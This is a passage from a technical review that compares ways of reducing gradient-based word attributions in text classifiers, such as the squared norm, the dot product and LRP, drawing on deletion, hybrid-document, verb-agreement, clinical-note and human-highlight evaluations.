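The common objection that deletion produces inputs unlike the training data is weaker for this network than for most, because words missing from the pre-trained vocabulary were also entered as zero vectors during training. Deleting a word can still affect how the network processes the words next to it, because a filter that covers two words loses half its input when one of them is deleted.

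### How often the rankings agree

In *What is Relevant in a Text Document?* (2016), Arras, Horn and colleagues repeated the test on three networks, with filters covering one, two or three words, and deleted up to 50 words per post. They added a run on the wrongly labelled posts, scoring words for the topic the network had predicted and deleting the highest-scoring words first. LRP changed accuracy the most in every run.

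The published version of *What is relevant in a text document?* also reports how often the two methods agree. On 1,165 posts about space, medicine and computer graphics, they chose the same top word in 81.9% of posts, the same top two words in 42.6%, the same top three in 15.8% and the same top four in 4.0%.

Some of the disagreement does not come from reducing a vector to one score. The same study scored words in a linear classifier that represents each word by one number based on its frequency, so there was nothing to reduce. Squared gradients and LRP still chose the same top word in only 50.9% of posts. The squared gradient is the word's squared weight, while the LRP score is the weight times the word's value, plus a constant. The rankings therefore differ only because LRP multiplies by the input and keeps the sign.

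Another experiment in the study measured how much the reduction loses. The researchers represented each post by a weighted sum of its word vectors and tested how well a simple nearest-neighbour classifier could recover the topic from that sum. For the two-word network, weighting each word by its LRP score gave an accuracy of 78.5%, and weighting by the squared norm gave 77.7%. Weighting every embedding dimension by its own score instead raised accuracy to 80.8% and 79.9%. Reducing 300 numbers to one lowered accuracy by about two percentage points, more than the difference between the methods. The test measures how well the weighted vectors separate topics, not how faithful the scores are.

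Squaring the norm does not change the order of deletion, but it did affect a similar experiment in the first study. Arras and colleagues plotted posts as weighted sums of word vectors. The plain L2 norm gave partly overlapping clusters, while the squared norm separated the topics about as well as LRP.

### Recurrent sentiment classifiers

Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, applied the test to an LSTM, a recurrent network that carries a memory along the text and controls what enters and leaves it with gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1. Their network read each film review sentence forwards and backwards and sorted it into one of five classes, from very negative to very positive. It represented each word with 60 numbers and was 46.3% accurate, so it misclassified more than half of the test sentences before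 any words were deleted.

The experiment used the 1,849 sentences with at least ten words and zeroed up to five words in each. LRP again had the largest effect, whether deletion started with the highest-scoring or the lowest-scoring words. The squared norm again did worse than random deletion when the lowest-scoring words were deleted first.

Their lists of extreme words for the class "very positive" suggest why. The words with the highest squared norms in the test set included "broken-down", "lackadaisical" and "mournfully", and those with the lowest included "into", "what" and "that". LRP gave its lowest scores to words such as "wrong", "forgettable" and "shame". The norm's problem therefore also affects the top of the ranking, which mixes words that support the class with words that oppose it. Deleting an opposing word from a correctly labelled sentence strengthens the correct prediction.

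These two studies compared the norm only with LRP. In 2019, Arras and colleagues added the dot-product score and several other methods, using the same sentiment network and the same 1,849 sentences. They deleted one, two or three words and joined the remaining text, and found that setting the embeddings to zero instead gave similar results.

They condensed the results into one number per method and direction. Random deletion scores 0, and 100 is the score of a method that zeroes each word in turn and scores it by the change in the probability of the true class, which is close to the test itself. A negative value means the method did worse than random deletion.

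| Score | Highest first, sentences initially right | Lowest first, sentences initially wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Squared L2 norm | 35 | −18 |
| Dot-product score | 66 | 31 |
| LRP, gates receive nothing | 97 | 49 |
| LRP, gates receive half | −3 | 3 |
| Zeroing one word, change in logit | 96 | 50 |
| Zeroing one word, change in probability | 100 | 100 |

The dot product beat the squared norm both when the highest-scoring words were deleted first and when the lowest-scoring words were. The standard deviations are below 16 points in the first case and below 5 in the second, so the gap is clearer for the lowest-scoring words. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues, 2019) extended the deletions to five words per sentence and found the same order among these three methods.

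In the last column of the table, zeroing a word and measuring the change in the logit scores only 50, half as much as measuring the change in the probability. Arras and colleagues explain that the logit ignores the scores of the other four classes. A word can leave the logit for "positive" unchanged and still cause a wrong label by raising the logit for "very positive". The squared norm, the dot product (which scores 31) and LRP were all applied to the logit, so part of their shortfall in that column probably comes from the choice of output and would remain under any reduction.

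### Adding and subtracting two numbers

No one knows the correct score for "fails" in a film review, but in the 2019 task of adding or subtracting two numbers, the correct scores follow from the task itself. The input is a sequence of number pairs. At two random positions, the first entry is a number to add or subtract and the second is zero. At every other position, the first entry is zero and the second is a number that the network should ignore.

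Arras and colleagues used LSTMs that were as small as possible, with one memory cell and 17 parameters. They trained them on sequences of 4 to 10 positions and tested them on sequences of 13 or 14. Only about half of the training runs for addition and a third of those for subtraction reached the required accuracy, and they kept 50 successful networks for each task.

An idealised addition network shows what the two reductions should give. Such a network would simply add up all the first entries, so its gradient would be (1, 0) at every position. Take a sequence of five pairs in which 0.8 and −0.5 are the relevant numbers, with a sum of 0.3:

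| Position | Input | Gradient | Dot-product score | Squared L2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0.7) | (1, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | (0.8, 0) | (1, 0) | 0.8 | 1 |
| 3 | (0, −0.6) | (1, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | (−0.5, 0) | (1, 0) | −0.5 | 1 |
| 5 | (0, 0.9) | (1, 0) | 0 | 1 |

The dot product recovers both numbers and gives zero to every other position. The squared norm is 1 at every position, because a number placed in the first entry of any pair would change the sum. It therefore can't correlate with the numbers, and on a test sequence of 13 or 14 positions, the two relevant ones would receive only about 15% of the total.

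The trained networks came close to this ideal for the dot product, which explains the near-perfect correlations reported earlier, even on subtraction, where the network has to remember which number came first. On addition, the two relevant positions received 99.7% of the total score. Arras and colleagues give no figures for the squared norm because it did poorly.

The dot product nearly matched LRP on arithmetic but fell well behind it when Arras and colleagues deleted words from film reviews. The arithmetic output is linear in the input, unlike that of the sentiment network. Zeroing one word at a time did best on the deletion test, which resembles the method, but failed on subtraction. The researchers consider the arithmetic task a necessary but not sufficient test of an explanation method. They also report that LRP does worse on it when the LSTM has more memory cells, perhaps because the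 gates then store some of the numbers.

### The reduction and the backward pass

LRP beat the squared norm in every deletion experiment, but it differs from the norm in more than the reduction. It reduces each vector by a signed sum, and it also changes how scores are propagated back through the network. Ancona and colleagues prove that the basic LRP rule equals the input multiplied by a modified gradient, which replaces the derivative at every non-linear unit with the ratio of the unit's output to its input. LRP therefore uses the same reduction as the dot product but a different backward pass.

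The difference is large where a unit's output has levelled off. LSTMs use the tanh function, which flattens near 1. At an input of 2, its output is 0.96 and its derivative is 0.07, so an ordinary gradient almost vanishes. The ratio of output to input is 0.48, nearly seven times the derivative. For a ReLU, which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, the ratio equals the derivative, so the two methods give the same result.

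The 2016 topic classifier's only non-linear steps are ReLUs and taking each filter's highest value, so LRP there should give nearly the same scores as the dot product. The match isn't exact, because Arras and colleagues added a small constant to avoid division by near-zero numbers and spread the network's bias terms over the inputs. Spreading the biases probably matters little, since it made only a slight difference when they tried LRP with and without this step on the sentiment network in 2017. The 2016 gap between LRP and the squared norm is therefore mostly evidence about the reduction, although they presented it as evidence for LRP.

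Separating the effects of the reduction and the backward pass in the LSTM results requires the 2019 table. The squared norm and the dot product start from the same gradient, so the gains from 35 to 66 and from −18 to 31 come from the reduction alone. The dot product and LRP share the reduction, so the further gains to 97 and 49 come from the backward pass. A bad backward pass can also cancel the benefit of a good reduction. An LSTM multiplies gates by signals, and LRP needs a rule for dividing the credit between them. When the gates received half the credit, the scores were still signed sums over the embedding dimensions, but deleting words by those scores was no better than deleting them at random.

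Moving from the squared norm to the dot product adds both the embedding and the sign, and none of these experiments tested the absolute dot product or the norm of the product, which would have separated their effects. The sign must matter for the lowest-scoring words, because a score that is never negative puts irrelevant words at the bottom. For the highest-scoring words, the data do not show how much of the gain comes from the sign and how much from the embedding.

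Later work from the group builds LRP explicitly on the dot product. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, compute LRP for BERT, GPT-2 and LLaMA-3 as gradient times input with an altered backward pass. One version treats the attention weights as constants. For the plain gradient, they try the L1 norm and the squared L2 norm and report whichever does better. They chose these two because both are sums over dimensions, so word scores add up to the score of a phrase.

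## Finding the relevant passage in a mixed document, 2018

Because deleting words can distort a text, Poerner and colleagues designed a test that keeps every sentence intact. They took documents with known labels, cut them into sentences, shuffled the sentences and joined them ten at a time into "hybrid documents". A classifier then assigned each hybrid document a class. Every sentence keeps the label of its original document, so the researchers know which sentences belong to the predicted class. They assume the most relevant word usually lies in one of those sentences, and a scoring method earns a hit if the word it scores highest for the predicted class is in one of them.

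One mixed document combines restaurant and shop reviews, and a network labelled it positive. It contains "All three were outstanding!" and, a few sentences later, "our guys are on lunch so we can't fit you in". A method fails to find the relevant passage if it gives its highest score to a word from a negative review.

The researchers used newsgroup posts on 20 topics and Yelp reviews, which they labelled positive or negative by star rating. They trained five networks on each collection: a convolutional network (CNN), an LSTM, a GRU (a simpler gated recurrent network), and quasi-recurrent versions of the LSTM and GRU, which replace much of the recurrent computation with convolutions. The networks correctly classified about 96% of ordinary Yelp reviews and 70% to 74% of ordinary newsgroup posts. The researchers discarded any mixture that a network assigned to a class none of its sentences had.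 This removed 14% to 20% of the newsgroup mixtures and almost none of the Yelp ones, leaving about 3,000 newsgroup mixtures and about 7,500 Yelp mixtures.

To show anything, a method must beat the hit rate of a randomly chosen word, which is about 20% on newsgroups and about 68% on Yelp. The Yelp rate is high because there are only two classes and the network tends to predict the one that takes up more of the text.

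### The same gradient, reduced in two ways

The table gives the percentage of hits for the L2 norm and the dot product, both computed from the gradient of the predicted class's logit. The integrated columns use the gradient averaged over 50 steps from a baseline of zero embeddings. The last two rows come from a separate test on verbs.

| Test and network | L2 norm | Dot product | L2 norm, integrated | Dot product, integrated | Random word |
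|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroups, GRU | 45 | 79 | 58 | 81 | 20 |
| Newsgroups, LSTM | 25 | 59 | 26 | 60 | 22 |
| Newsgroups, CNN | 79 | 89 | 82 | 89 | 21 |
| Yelp, GRU | 61 | 88 | 71 | 84 | 69 |
| Yelp, LSTM | 67 | 81 | 69 | 85 | 70 |
| Yelp, CNN | 68 | 86 | 70 | 87 | 66 |
| Verb agreement, GRU | 48 | 81 | 69 | 90 | 27 |
| Verb agreement, LSTM | 63 | 73 | 68 | 78 | 27 |

The dot product beat the norm for every network on every test, with and without integration. On the mixed documents, the choice of reduction mattered much more than integration. For the newsgroup LSTM, the dot product added 34 points and integration added one. Poerner and colleagues had expected integration to help there because they suspected that the LSTM's tanh units had levelled off. They suggest that 50 integration steps may have been too few.

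On newsgroups, LRP and the dot product were closest on the CNN, where their scores were almost identical, as expected for a network built on ReLUs. On the LSTM, LRP reached 79% and the dot product 59%, so the backward pass again mattered in addition to the reduction.

On Yelp, differentiating the probability often worked better than differentiating the logit. The dot product's score rose from 86% to 95% on the CNN and from 88% to 92% on the GRU. According to the researchers, a network with two output logits is under little pressure to keep the classes apart, so some evidence for "positive" shows up only in the "negative" logit.

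### Finding the subject of a verb

The verb test uses unaltered sentences from English Wikipedia. A network reads the words before a verb and predicts whether the verb will be singular or plural. The subject determines the verb's number, so it should have the highest score when the prediction is right. For example, "link" should score highest in "the link provided by the editor above", where the next word is "encourages". The noun "editor" is also singular, but it counts only under a more lenient measure that accepts any noun of the predicted number. The networks were about 99% accurate, and the test covered about 1.4 million sentences.

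English subjects often come right before their verbs, so always choosing the last word finds the subject 66% of the time. With the plain gradient, the GRU's dot product scored 81% and its norm 48%. On the two quasi-recurrent networks, the dot product scored 62% and 56%, below the last-word rule, and the norm scored 23% and 19%, below random choice. Integration helped far more here than on the mixed documents. It raised the dot product to between 78% and 90% on the four networks, while the norm reached 51% to 69%, at best about level with the last-word rule.

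Both tests use imperfect ground truth. A positive review can contain a complaint. In "few if any events in history", followed by "are", the word "few" is a sensible clue for the plural but counts as a miss because it is not a noun. Poerner and colleagues therefore trust the comparisons between methods more than the absolute figures. The tests also check only one word per text. Arras and colleagues, who rebuilt the verb test in 2025 for BERT, GPT-2 and LLaMA-3, also measure what fraction of the positive relevance falls on the subject.

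### Evidence for a class and evidence against it

Poerner and colleagues assume that the norm did badly because it has no sign, a weakness the deletion tests had already shown. Suppose that in a mixed review labelled positive, "outstanding" raises the logit by 2 and "rude" lowers it by 3. An unsigned score based on the size of these effects ranks "rude" first, which is a miss, while a signed score ranks "outstanding" first, which is a hit. The mixing guarantees that many texts contain words like "rude", so the design penalises any unsigned score.

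If every word in a text either supports the predicted class or has no effect, the signed dot product and its absolute value rank the words identically, so any gap between the dot product and the norm must come from the embedding. Like the deletion experiments, the mixed-document test left out the absolute dot product, so it can't directly separate the effect of the sign from the effect of the embedding.

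The Yelp scores fit the explanation that at least part of the gap comes from the sign. With two classes, a strongly worded sentence from either class moves the logit, so a score that ignores direction should land in the predicted class about as often as that class occurs in the text. The norm scored 61% to 70% on the five networks, against 66% to 70% for random words. On newsgroups, a sentence about hockey may not affect the logit for space at all, and there the norm did beat random choice.

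Opposing evidence explains the scores on unmixed posts less well. The researchers tested the methods on medicine and electronics posts in which a person had listed the relevant words, using the 137 to 150 posts that each network labelled correctly. Each post is about one topic, so the gap between the norm and the dot product should have shrunk. On the CNN it did, from 10 points to 5 (74% for the norm, 79% for the dot product), but on the GRU it grew from 34 points to 54 (26% and 80%). Both reductions did badly on the LSTM, at 7% and 14%, while LRP scored 74%. The sample is small, agreement with the human lists measures plausibility, and a post on one topic can still contain words that suggest another. Even so, opposing evidence alone doesn't easily explain the GRU result, or the norm's good score on the CNN's mixed newsgroup posts, which were full of other topics.

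The verb test offers a cleaner contrast because a wrong prediction guarantees a conflict. If the network predicts "plural" for a singular verb, the subject is singular, and a score that ignores direction may well rank it first. Under the lenient measure, the LSTM's norm scored 73% and its dot product 81% when the prediction was right, compared with 19% and 46% when it was wrong, so the gap grew from 8 points to 27. The gap stayed at 33 points on the GRU and narrowed on the two quasi-recurrent networks, partly because the norm was already below chance on the correct predictions. With integrated gradients, the gap grew on three of the four networks and barely changed on the fourth. Conflict therefore tends to increase the signed score's advantage, but a good part of that advantage remains without conflict.

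*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) compares signed scores with their absolute values on ordinary texts. On MNLI, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, integrated gradients scored 18.6 for faithfulness with signs and 9.0 without. Signs can therefore help even in unmixed texts, presumably because these also contain words that count against the prediction. Gradient times input showed the opposite pattern, scoring −0.5 with signs and 5.2 without. Both patterns also appeared on CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatical. Signs help only if they are usually right, and a single gradient may estimate the direction of a token's effect too poorly for that.

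Signed scores don't always do better on mixed text either. Wang, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *B-cos LM*, adapted the hybrid documents for BERT. They joined equal-length segments from texts of different classes and measured how much of the positive score for each class fell in its own segment. Attention weights score exactly 50%, since they are the same whichever class one explains. Gradient times input, with a signed sum over the embedding dimensions, scored 45% on news topics, 49% on film reviews and 47% on hate speech. A version of integrated gradients with the same signed sum scored 59% to 66%, so the problem lay in the plain gradient and not in the sum. Bastings and colleagues also found that gradient times input behaves differently on BERT and on LSTMs.

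### Clinical notes with a known labelling rule

Sushil and colleagues compared three reductions before choosing one for a larger system, and their test happens to leave the sign out of the comparison. They built 70,000 artificial documents from sentences in hospital records. In 50,000 of them, one sentence mentions an infection, six mention signs of inflammation such as tachycardia, and ten mention neither. The other 20,000 contain only unrelated sentences. A document counts as septic if its infection term and at least two of its inflammation terms appear without negation. The keywords and their negation markers therefore determine the label.

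The researchers trained four LSTMs, with 50 or 100 hidden units and embeddings of 50 or 100 dimensions. For each document with keywords, they ranked the words by the absolute value of their scores and took as many of the top words as the document had relevant words. Sushil, Šuster and Daelemans (2019), in *Synthetic dataset to explain and evaluate rules learned by RNNs*, give the example "No evidence of infection was found. Altered mental status exists." This text has seven relevant words, so a method whose top seven include five of them scores 71.4%. The table gives the averages. The sum gives the same ranking as the absolute value of the signed mean.

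| LSTM units, embedding size | Classifier accuracy | Squared L2 norm | Sum of gradient | Dot product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 100 | 96.5 | 17.8 | 13.7 | 26.0 |
| 100, 50 | 95.5 | 23.7 | 21.5 | 35.4 |
| 50, 100 | 92.0 | 38.2 | 33.5 | 50.2 |
| 50, 50 | 92.4 | 26.5 | 25.1 | 36.1 |

The dot product recovered 8 to 12 points more of the relevant words than the norm on every network. The sign can't explain this, because the ranking ignores it and the list of relevant words includes evidence on both sides. The gain must come from multiplying by the embedding and adding the products before taking the absolute value. The plain sum was the worst of the three throughout. Sushil, Suster and Daelemans (2021), in *Contextual explanation rules for neural clinical classifiers*, also tried the maximum over dimensions, which gave the same patterns as the norm.

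The sum and the dot product often had opposite signs for the same word. A positive gradient entry raises the sum but lowers the dot product if the matching embedding component is negative. In a note that the network correctly labelled non-septic, the dot product was positive for "negative" and "infection" (the note reported a test "negative for infection") and negative for "altered mental status" and "hyperglycemia". These signs matched the labelling rule, but those of the sum did not. The researchers treat this as a single example.

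All the scores are low, and the most accurate network has the lowest. Sushil and colleagues suggest that this network relied on words outside the list of negation markers. The list is also imprecise. It includes "no", "signs" and "of" in "no signs of infection", where "no" might be enough, and it leaves out punctuation that shows where a negation ends. The scores measure agreement with the labelling rule, which a network can partly bypass.

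The researchers then used the dot-product scores to distil each network into a list of if-then rules. They averaged word scores over phrases of one to four words, allowing up to two skipped words, and kept the 5,000 phrases with the largest total absolute scores. They converted each phrase's score to one of five levels, from strongly negative through absent to strongly positive, and used an algorithm to learn rules that predict the network's output from these levels. On unseen artificial documents, the rules matched the networks' predictions with an F1 score (a measure of agreement that balances the two classes) of 98% to nearly 100%, compared with 76% to 84% for rules learned only from which phrases were present. A norm is never negative, so it could not have supplied the negative levels. But the researchers built no rules from the other two reductions, so these figures show the value of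 using gradient scores, not whether the dot product is better than the other reductions.

On real hospital discharge notes, 16 rules reproduced the classifier's decisions with an F1 score of 97.9%, while the version without gradients needed 825 rules and reached 61.7%. The first rule labels a patient septic if the phrase "sepsis major surgical" has a strongly positive score, so the classifier had learned to look for the diagnosis in the note.

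## Mean against L2 norm on five properties of an explanation, 2020

The tests on convolutional and recurrent networks mostly favoured the dot product over the gradient norm. In 2020, Atanasova and colleagues found a large gap in favour of the norm, in a study that also covered BERT. They compared explanation methods on three tasks, three kinds of network and five properties, and reduced every gradient-based score with both the mean and the L2 norm.

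In all three datasets, people had highlighted the words that justify each label. In e-SNLI, a model decides whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. The average pair has 27 tokens, about five of them highlighted. The film reviews average 835 tokens, with 56 highlighted. The tweets, which a model sorts by sentiment, average about 20 tokens, half of them highlighted. For each dataset, the researchers trained a CNN, an LSTM and BERT from five random seeds each and averaged the results.

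They measured five properties of the scores:

- Human agreement is how high the scores for the correct label rank the tokens that people highlighted.
- Confidence indication is how well a regression can predict the model's confidence from the differences between the scores for the predicted class and those for the other classes.
- Faithfulness is how quickly the model's performance falls as the researchers mask tokens, starting with the highest-scoring ones.
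- Consistency across models is whether two copies of a network with similar internal activations for a text also give it similar scores.
- Consistency across data is whether two texts that produce similar activations in one network also get similar scores.

The researchers rescaled each measure to run from 0 to 1 and averaged the five. Higher is better in this table:

| Network and dataset | Gradient times input, mean | Gradient times input, L2 | Plain gradient, mean | Plain gradient, L2 | Random scores |
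|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, e-SNLI | .364 | .796 | .772 | .781 | .201 |
| BERT, reviews | .432 | .676 | .671 | .687 | .517 |
| BERT, tweets | .307 | .754 | .707 | .696 | .185 |
| CNN, e-SNLI | .576 | .881 | .853 | .875 | .209 |
| CNN, reviews | .662 | .759 | .712 | .796 | .468 |
| CNN, tweets | .613 | .636 | .595 | .631 | .384 |
| LSTM, e-SNLI | .432 | .820 | .795 | .800 | .166 |
| LSTM, reviews | .481 | .685 | .568 | .583 | .343 |
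| LSTM, tweets | .441 | .693 | .702 | .704 | .225 |

For gradient times input, L2 scored higher than the mean in all nine rows, with the widest margins on BERT. For the plain gradient, the two usually differed by no more than two or three points, and the mean was slightly ahead for BERT on tweets. The combined score is hard to interpret by itself, since random scores reached .517 for BERT on reviews, higher than gradient times input with the mean.

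### The gap on each property

Averaging the five properties could hide a tie on faithfulness if the other scores differ widely. The study's appendix lists each property separately. This table shows the results for gradient times input on BERT and e-SNLI. The mean is the dot-product score divided by *d*, and L2 is the norm of the product. The last column counts across all nine pairs of network and dataset.

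| Property | Better when | Dot product | Norm of the product | Random scores | Pairs in which the norm did better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human agreement | higher | .356 | .624 | .297 | 8 of 9 |
| Confidence indication (error) | lower | .079 | .078 | .087 | 2 of 9 |
| Faithfulness (area under the masking curve) | lower | 56.98 | 37.05 | 56.05 | 9 of 9 |
| Consistency across models | higher | −.102 | .311 | −.004 | 8 of 9 |
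| Consistency across data | higher | .319 | .399 | .047 | 6 of 9 |

The L2 norm also did better than the dot product on faithfulness alone, where lower scores are better. On BERT, masking tokens in order of their dot product hurt performance no faster than masking them at random, on both e-SNLI and the tweets (55.52 against 56.45 for random order). The norm of the product scored about 37 on both. On the film reviews, the norm scored 50.22, better than the dot product (64.47) but no better than random order (49.26), with standard deviations close to 9.

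Confidence indication is the exception. On the CNN, the dot product predicted confidence with an error of .110 on e-SNLI, .071 on reviews and .090 on tweets, against .140, .130 and .114 for the norm. This CNN uses ReLUs, like the 2016 topic classifier, so the dot products for a class add up to roughly that class's logit, apart from the bias terms. The difference between two classes' totals is therefore close to the difference between their logits, which determines the model's confidence. Norms don't add up to the logits in this way. On BERT and the LSTM, the errors of the two reductions were within .003 of each other.

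### Why averaging is not the cause

Atanasova and colleagues conjecture that the mean does badly because averaging so many values smooths out the differences, while the L2 norm amplifies them. This can't be right for gradient times input. Dividing by *d* doesn't reorder the tokens, so human agreement and faithfulness stay the same. The two consistency measures are rank correlations, which a constant factor doesn't affect, and a regression can compensate for the factor by adjusting its weights.

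The plain gradient also contradicts the conjecture, because its mean averages just as many numbers and still ties with the L2 norm. Zaman and Belinkov found the same tie in 2022 with a plain-gradient method that takes absolute values before averaging. Atanasova and colleagues describe their method only as the gradient of the output with respect to the input, but their results suggest that it also takes absolute values first.

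Another method in the study shows what happens without the absolute values. Guided backpropagation changes how gradients pass through ReLU units, letting only positive ones through. BERT uses a smoother function, GELU, in place of ReLU, so on BERT the method has nothing to change and should return the plain gradient with its signs. The L2 results bear this out. On e-SNLI, the plain gradient and guided backpropagation both have a masking score of 38.01 and a human agreement of .615. The mean of guided backpropagation on BERT is therefore the signed mean of the plain gradient, and the study contains five reductions of a single gradient:

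| Label in the study | What it computes on BERT | Masking score, e-SNLI (lower is better) | Human agreement, e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient, mean | mean of absolute values | 37.98 | .614 |
| Guided backpropagation, mean | signed mean | 53.43 | .340 |
| Plain gradient, L2 | L2 norm | 38.01 | .615 |
| Gradient times input, mean | dot product divided by *d* | 56.98 | .356 |
| Gradient times input, L2 | norm of the product | 37.05 | .624 |

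Two of these rows start from the same gradient and are labeled "mean", yet their masking scores differ by 15 points. The three reductions that discard signs before adding score within a point of one another, whether or not they multiply by the embedding. The two that add signed numbers score close to a random order.

Zaman and Belinkov repeated the human-agreement test on e-SNLI with three BERT models and found the same pattern. Gradient times input scored .395 with the mean and .651 with L2. The plain gradient scored .653 with both, and guided backpropagation scored .413 with the mean and .653 with L2. A reader who sees only "mean aggregation" in a results table therefore can't tell whether it is one of the best or one of the worst reductions for BERT.

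What remains is the effect of signs, which works in two ways. Positive and negative products cancel within a token, and tokens with a negative total drop to the bottom of the ranking. An idealised case shows how much damage the two can do. Suppose the products $g_{ij}e_{ij}$ have fixed sizes but independent random signs. The dot product then has an average of zero and a variance of

$$\operatorname{Var}\Big(\sum_j g_{ij}e_{ij}\Big) = \sum_j (g_{ij}e_{ij})^2,$$

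which is the square of the norm of the product. In other words, the dot product is the norm of the product multiplied by a random number of typical size 1, which is as likely to be negative as positive.

When one token's norm is three times another's, the norm always ranks that token higher. The signed dot product does so only half the time, because the score with the larger magnitude is as likely to be negative as positive. The absolute dot product ranks that token higher about 80% of the time, because cancellation still makes some of its scores small. In this case, the sign causes most of the errors, and taking the absolute value removes some of them.

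BERT's gradients are not pure noise in this sense, because its dot-product scores agreed with people slightly more than random scores did. But the masking results on e-SNLI and the tweets are close to what the idealised case predicts. Atanasova and colleagues did not test the absolute dot product, so their data cannot show how much of the gap comes from sign and how much from cancellation.

### Signed scores in the masking test

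The results for the CNN are harder to explain. In 2016, Arras and colleagues found that deleting words by a signed score close to the dot product lowered a CNN's accuracy faster than deleting them by gradient norm. But here the dot product had masking scores of 47.06 on e-SNLI, 62.05 on reviews and 64.45 on tweets, compared with 34.16, 49.04 and 35.67 for the gradient norm. Random signs are unlikely to be the cause, because the same CNN's dot products predicted its confidence well.

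The study also tested three methods that compute no gradients but, like the dot product, can give negative scores. Occlusion replaces one token at a time with zeros and records the change in the output, Shapley value sampling averages a token's effect over many combinations of removed tokens, and LIME fits a linear model to the outputs for altered copies of the text. In all nine pairs of network and dataset, every method that can give negative scores did worse on masking than every method that cannot.

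Occlusion's poor masking scores are strange, since a version of it set the standard of 100 in Arras and colleagues' deletion test. With BERT on e-SNLI, its ranking agreed with people far better than random scores did (.537 against .297), yet its masking score was 55.24, about the same as random order. On the film reviews, its masking score was 69.00, much worse than random order.

One possible cause is the choice of class. Human agreement is defined using the scores for the correct label, but the definition of the masking test doesn't specify a class. If the masking order came from the scores for another class, a signed method would mask evidence against the correct label first, and the model would keep its performance for longer. A norm would be affected much less, because it ignores direction and a token that strongly affects one class usually affects the others. The results aren't enough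 to confirm this. The masking test also differs from occlusion in that it uses a mask token instead of zeros and removes at least a tenth of the text at a time.

The occlusion result is still unexplained, so the masking figures are weaker evidence against the dot product than their size suggests. They are more reliable evidence that the L1 norm, the L2 norm and the norm of the product perform about equally, because a problem with signs would not affect any of these three.

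### Negative scores and human highlights

Human agreement is more visibly biased against signed scores because of what the highlights record. According to *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020), e-SNLI annotators saw both sentences and the correct label, and highlighted the words they considered essential for that label. Each word is either highlighted or not, so the highlights can't show how important a word is or whether it counts against the label.

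The measure, average precision, goes down the ranking and, at each highlighted word, notes what fraction of the words so far are highlighted. It then averages these fractions. Take an e-SNLI pair with the label "contradiction", in which an adult "holds a stick" in the premise and is "empty-handed" in the hypothesis. People highlighted both phrases. Suppose a model gives four of the words these scores for "contradiction":

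| Word | Highlighted | Score |
|---|---|---|
| empty-handed | yes | 2.0 |
| stick | yes | −1.5 |
| black | no | 0.4 |
| adult | no | 0.1 |

The signed ranking puts "empty-handed" first and "stick" last, so precision at the two highlighted words is 1/1 and 2/4, and the average precision is 0.75. Ranking by absolute value puts both highlighted words first, and the average precision is 1. The signed scores may still describe the model accurately, since it might treat "stick" on its own as a hint of some other label. People highlighted "stick" because the contradiction depends on comparing it with "empty-handed". The test counts the word's negative score as a mistake, although the model did use the word.

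A signed score should lose the most on tasks that depend on comparing two texts. It should lose less on film reviews, where people highlight the passages that support the label and usually leave opposing words unmarked. The evidence is mixed, since the dot product agreed with people better than the norm of the product only for the CNN on film reviews, by .121 to .113. For BERT on film reviews, the norm agreed better, by .193 to .118.

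The instructions to annotators also shaped the highlights. According to *Teach Me to Explain* (2021), a review of explanation datasets, annotators had to highlight at least one premise word for entailment and at least one word in each sentence for contradiction. For neutral pairs, they could highlight only words in the hypothesis. A model that compares the two sentences to conclude "neutral" must use the premise, but any premise word near the top of its ranking counts as an error. *e-SNLI* (2018), which introduced the highlights, suggested that they could be used to evaluate explanations that consist of a subset of the input. A set of selected words fits that description better than a list of signed numbers.

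Atanasova and colleagues also computed human agreement for networks with random weights. On e-SNLI, the gradient norm of an untrained LSTM scored .410, higher than the .364 for the dot product of the trained LSTM. Part of the norm's agreement with people on the LSTM therefore can't come from anything the network learned about the task. It may come from position, since the rule for neutral pairs concentrates highlights in the hypothesis and an LSTM's gradients tend to vary with a word's place in the text. This objection does not apply to BERT, because its untrained network scored .255, which is below random scores.

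### How later work used the result

Zaman and Belinkov recommended the L2 norm for most attribution methods, for both plausibility and faithfulness. They based the faithfulness recommendation partly on a test that compares scores across translations. They also used the L2 norm to build a dataset. They scored English sentence pairs with the L2 norm of the gradient, highlighted every word above a fixed threshold, and transferred the highlights to translations of the same sentences. When annotators corrected a sample of 30 English pairs, the automatic highlights matched the corrected ones with an F1 score of .79. The researchers advise caution with the dataset. One reason that applies here is that using these highlights to compare reductions would partly measure how closely each reduction resembles the L2 norm.

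The two meanings of "mean" also caused trouble in later work. *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues, 2021) searched for spurious clues in training data. According to Bastings and colleagues, it used the signed mean of the gradient and cited the 2020 study for it. The plain-gradient mean had done well in that study because it averaged absolute values. Bastings and colleagues blame the signed mean for the 2021 paper's accuracy of only 12% to 13% on planted clues.

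Most later papers that needed a single score per token from BERT used the L2 norm, though not always because of the 2020 study. *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP* (2022) takes the L2 norm of the gradient of the correct label's logit. It also uses a smoothed version, which adds random noise to the embeddings several times and averages the norms, so the gradients of the noisy copies don't cancel out. *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience* (2022) uses the same norm, based on evidence from Bastings and colleagues, and required only a method that reliably identifies important tokens. *GBC* still offered the signed product in 2026, alongside the L1 norm.

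## Planted shortcuts in BERT and LSTM classifiers, 2021 to 2022

Bastings and colleagues tested scoring methods with planted tokens that they knew the finished classifier relied on. This leaves much less doubt about which words the model used than masking curves or human highlights do. On BERT, the L1 and L2 norms of the gradient identified the planted tokens almost perfectly, while the dot product mostly failed. On an LSTM, the dot product usually did better than the norms.

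### Planting a rule and checking that the model learned it

The experiment imitates a common fault. Film reviews on IMDB sometimes contain a rating such as "3 out of 10", and a classifier can learn to read the rating and largely ignore the review. Researchers call such a rule a shortcut. Bastings and colleagues invented tokens that don't occur in the data, such as "#0" and "#1", and made them decide the label in one of three ways:

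- Single token: "#0" anywhere in the text means label 0, and "#1" means label 1.
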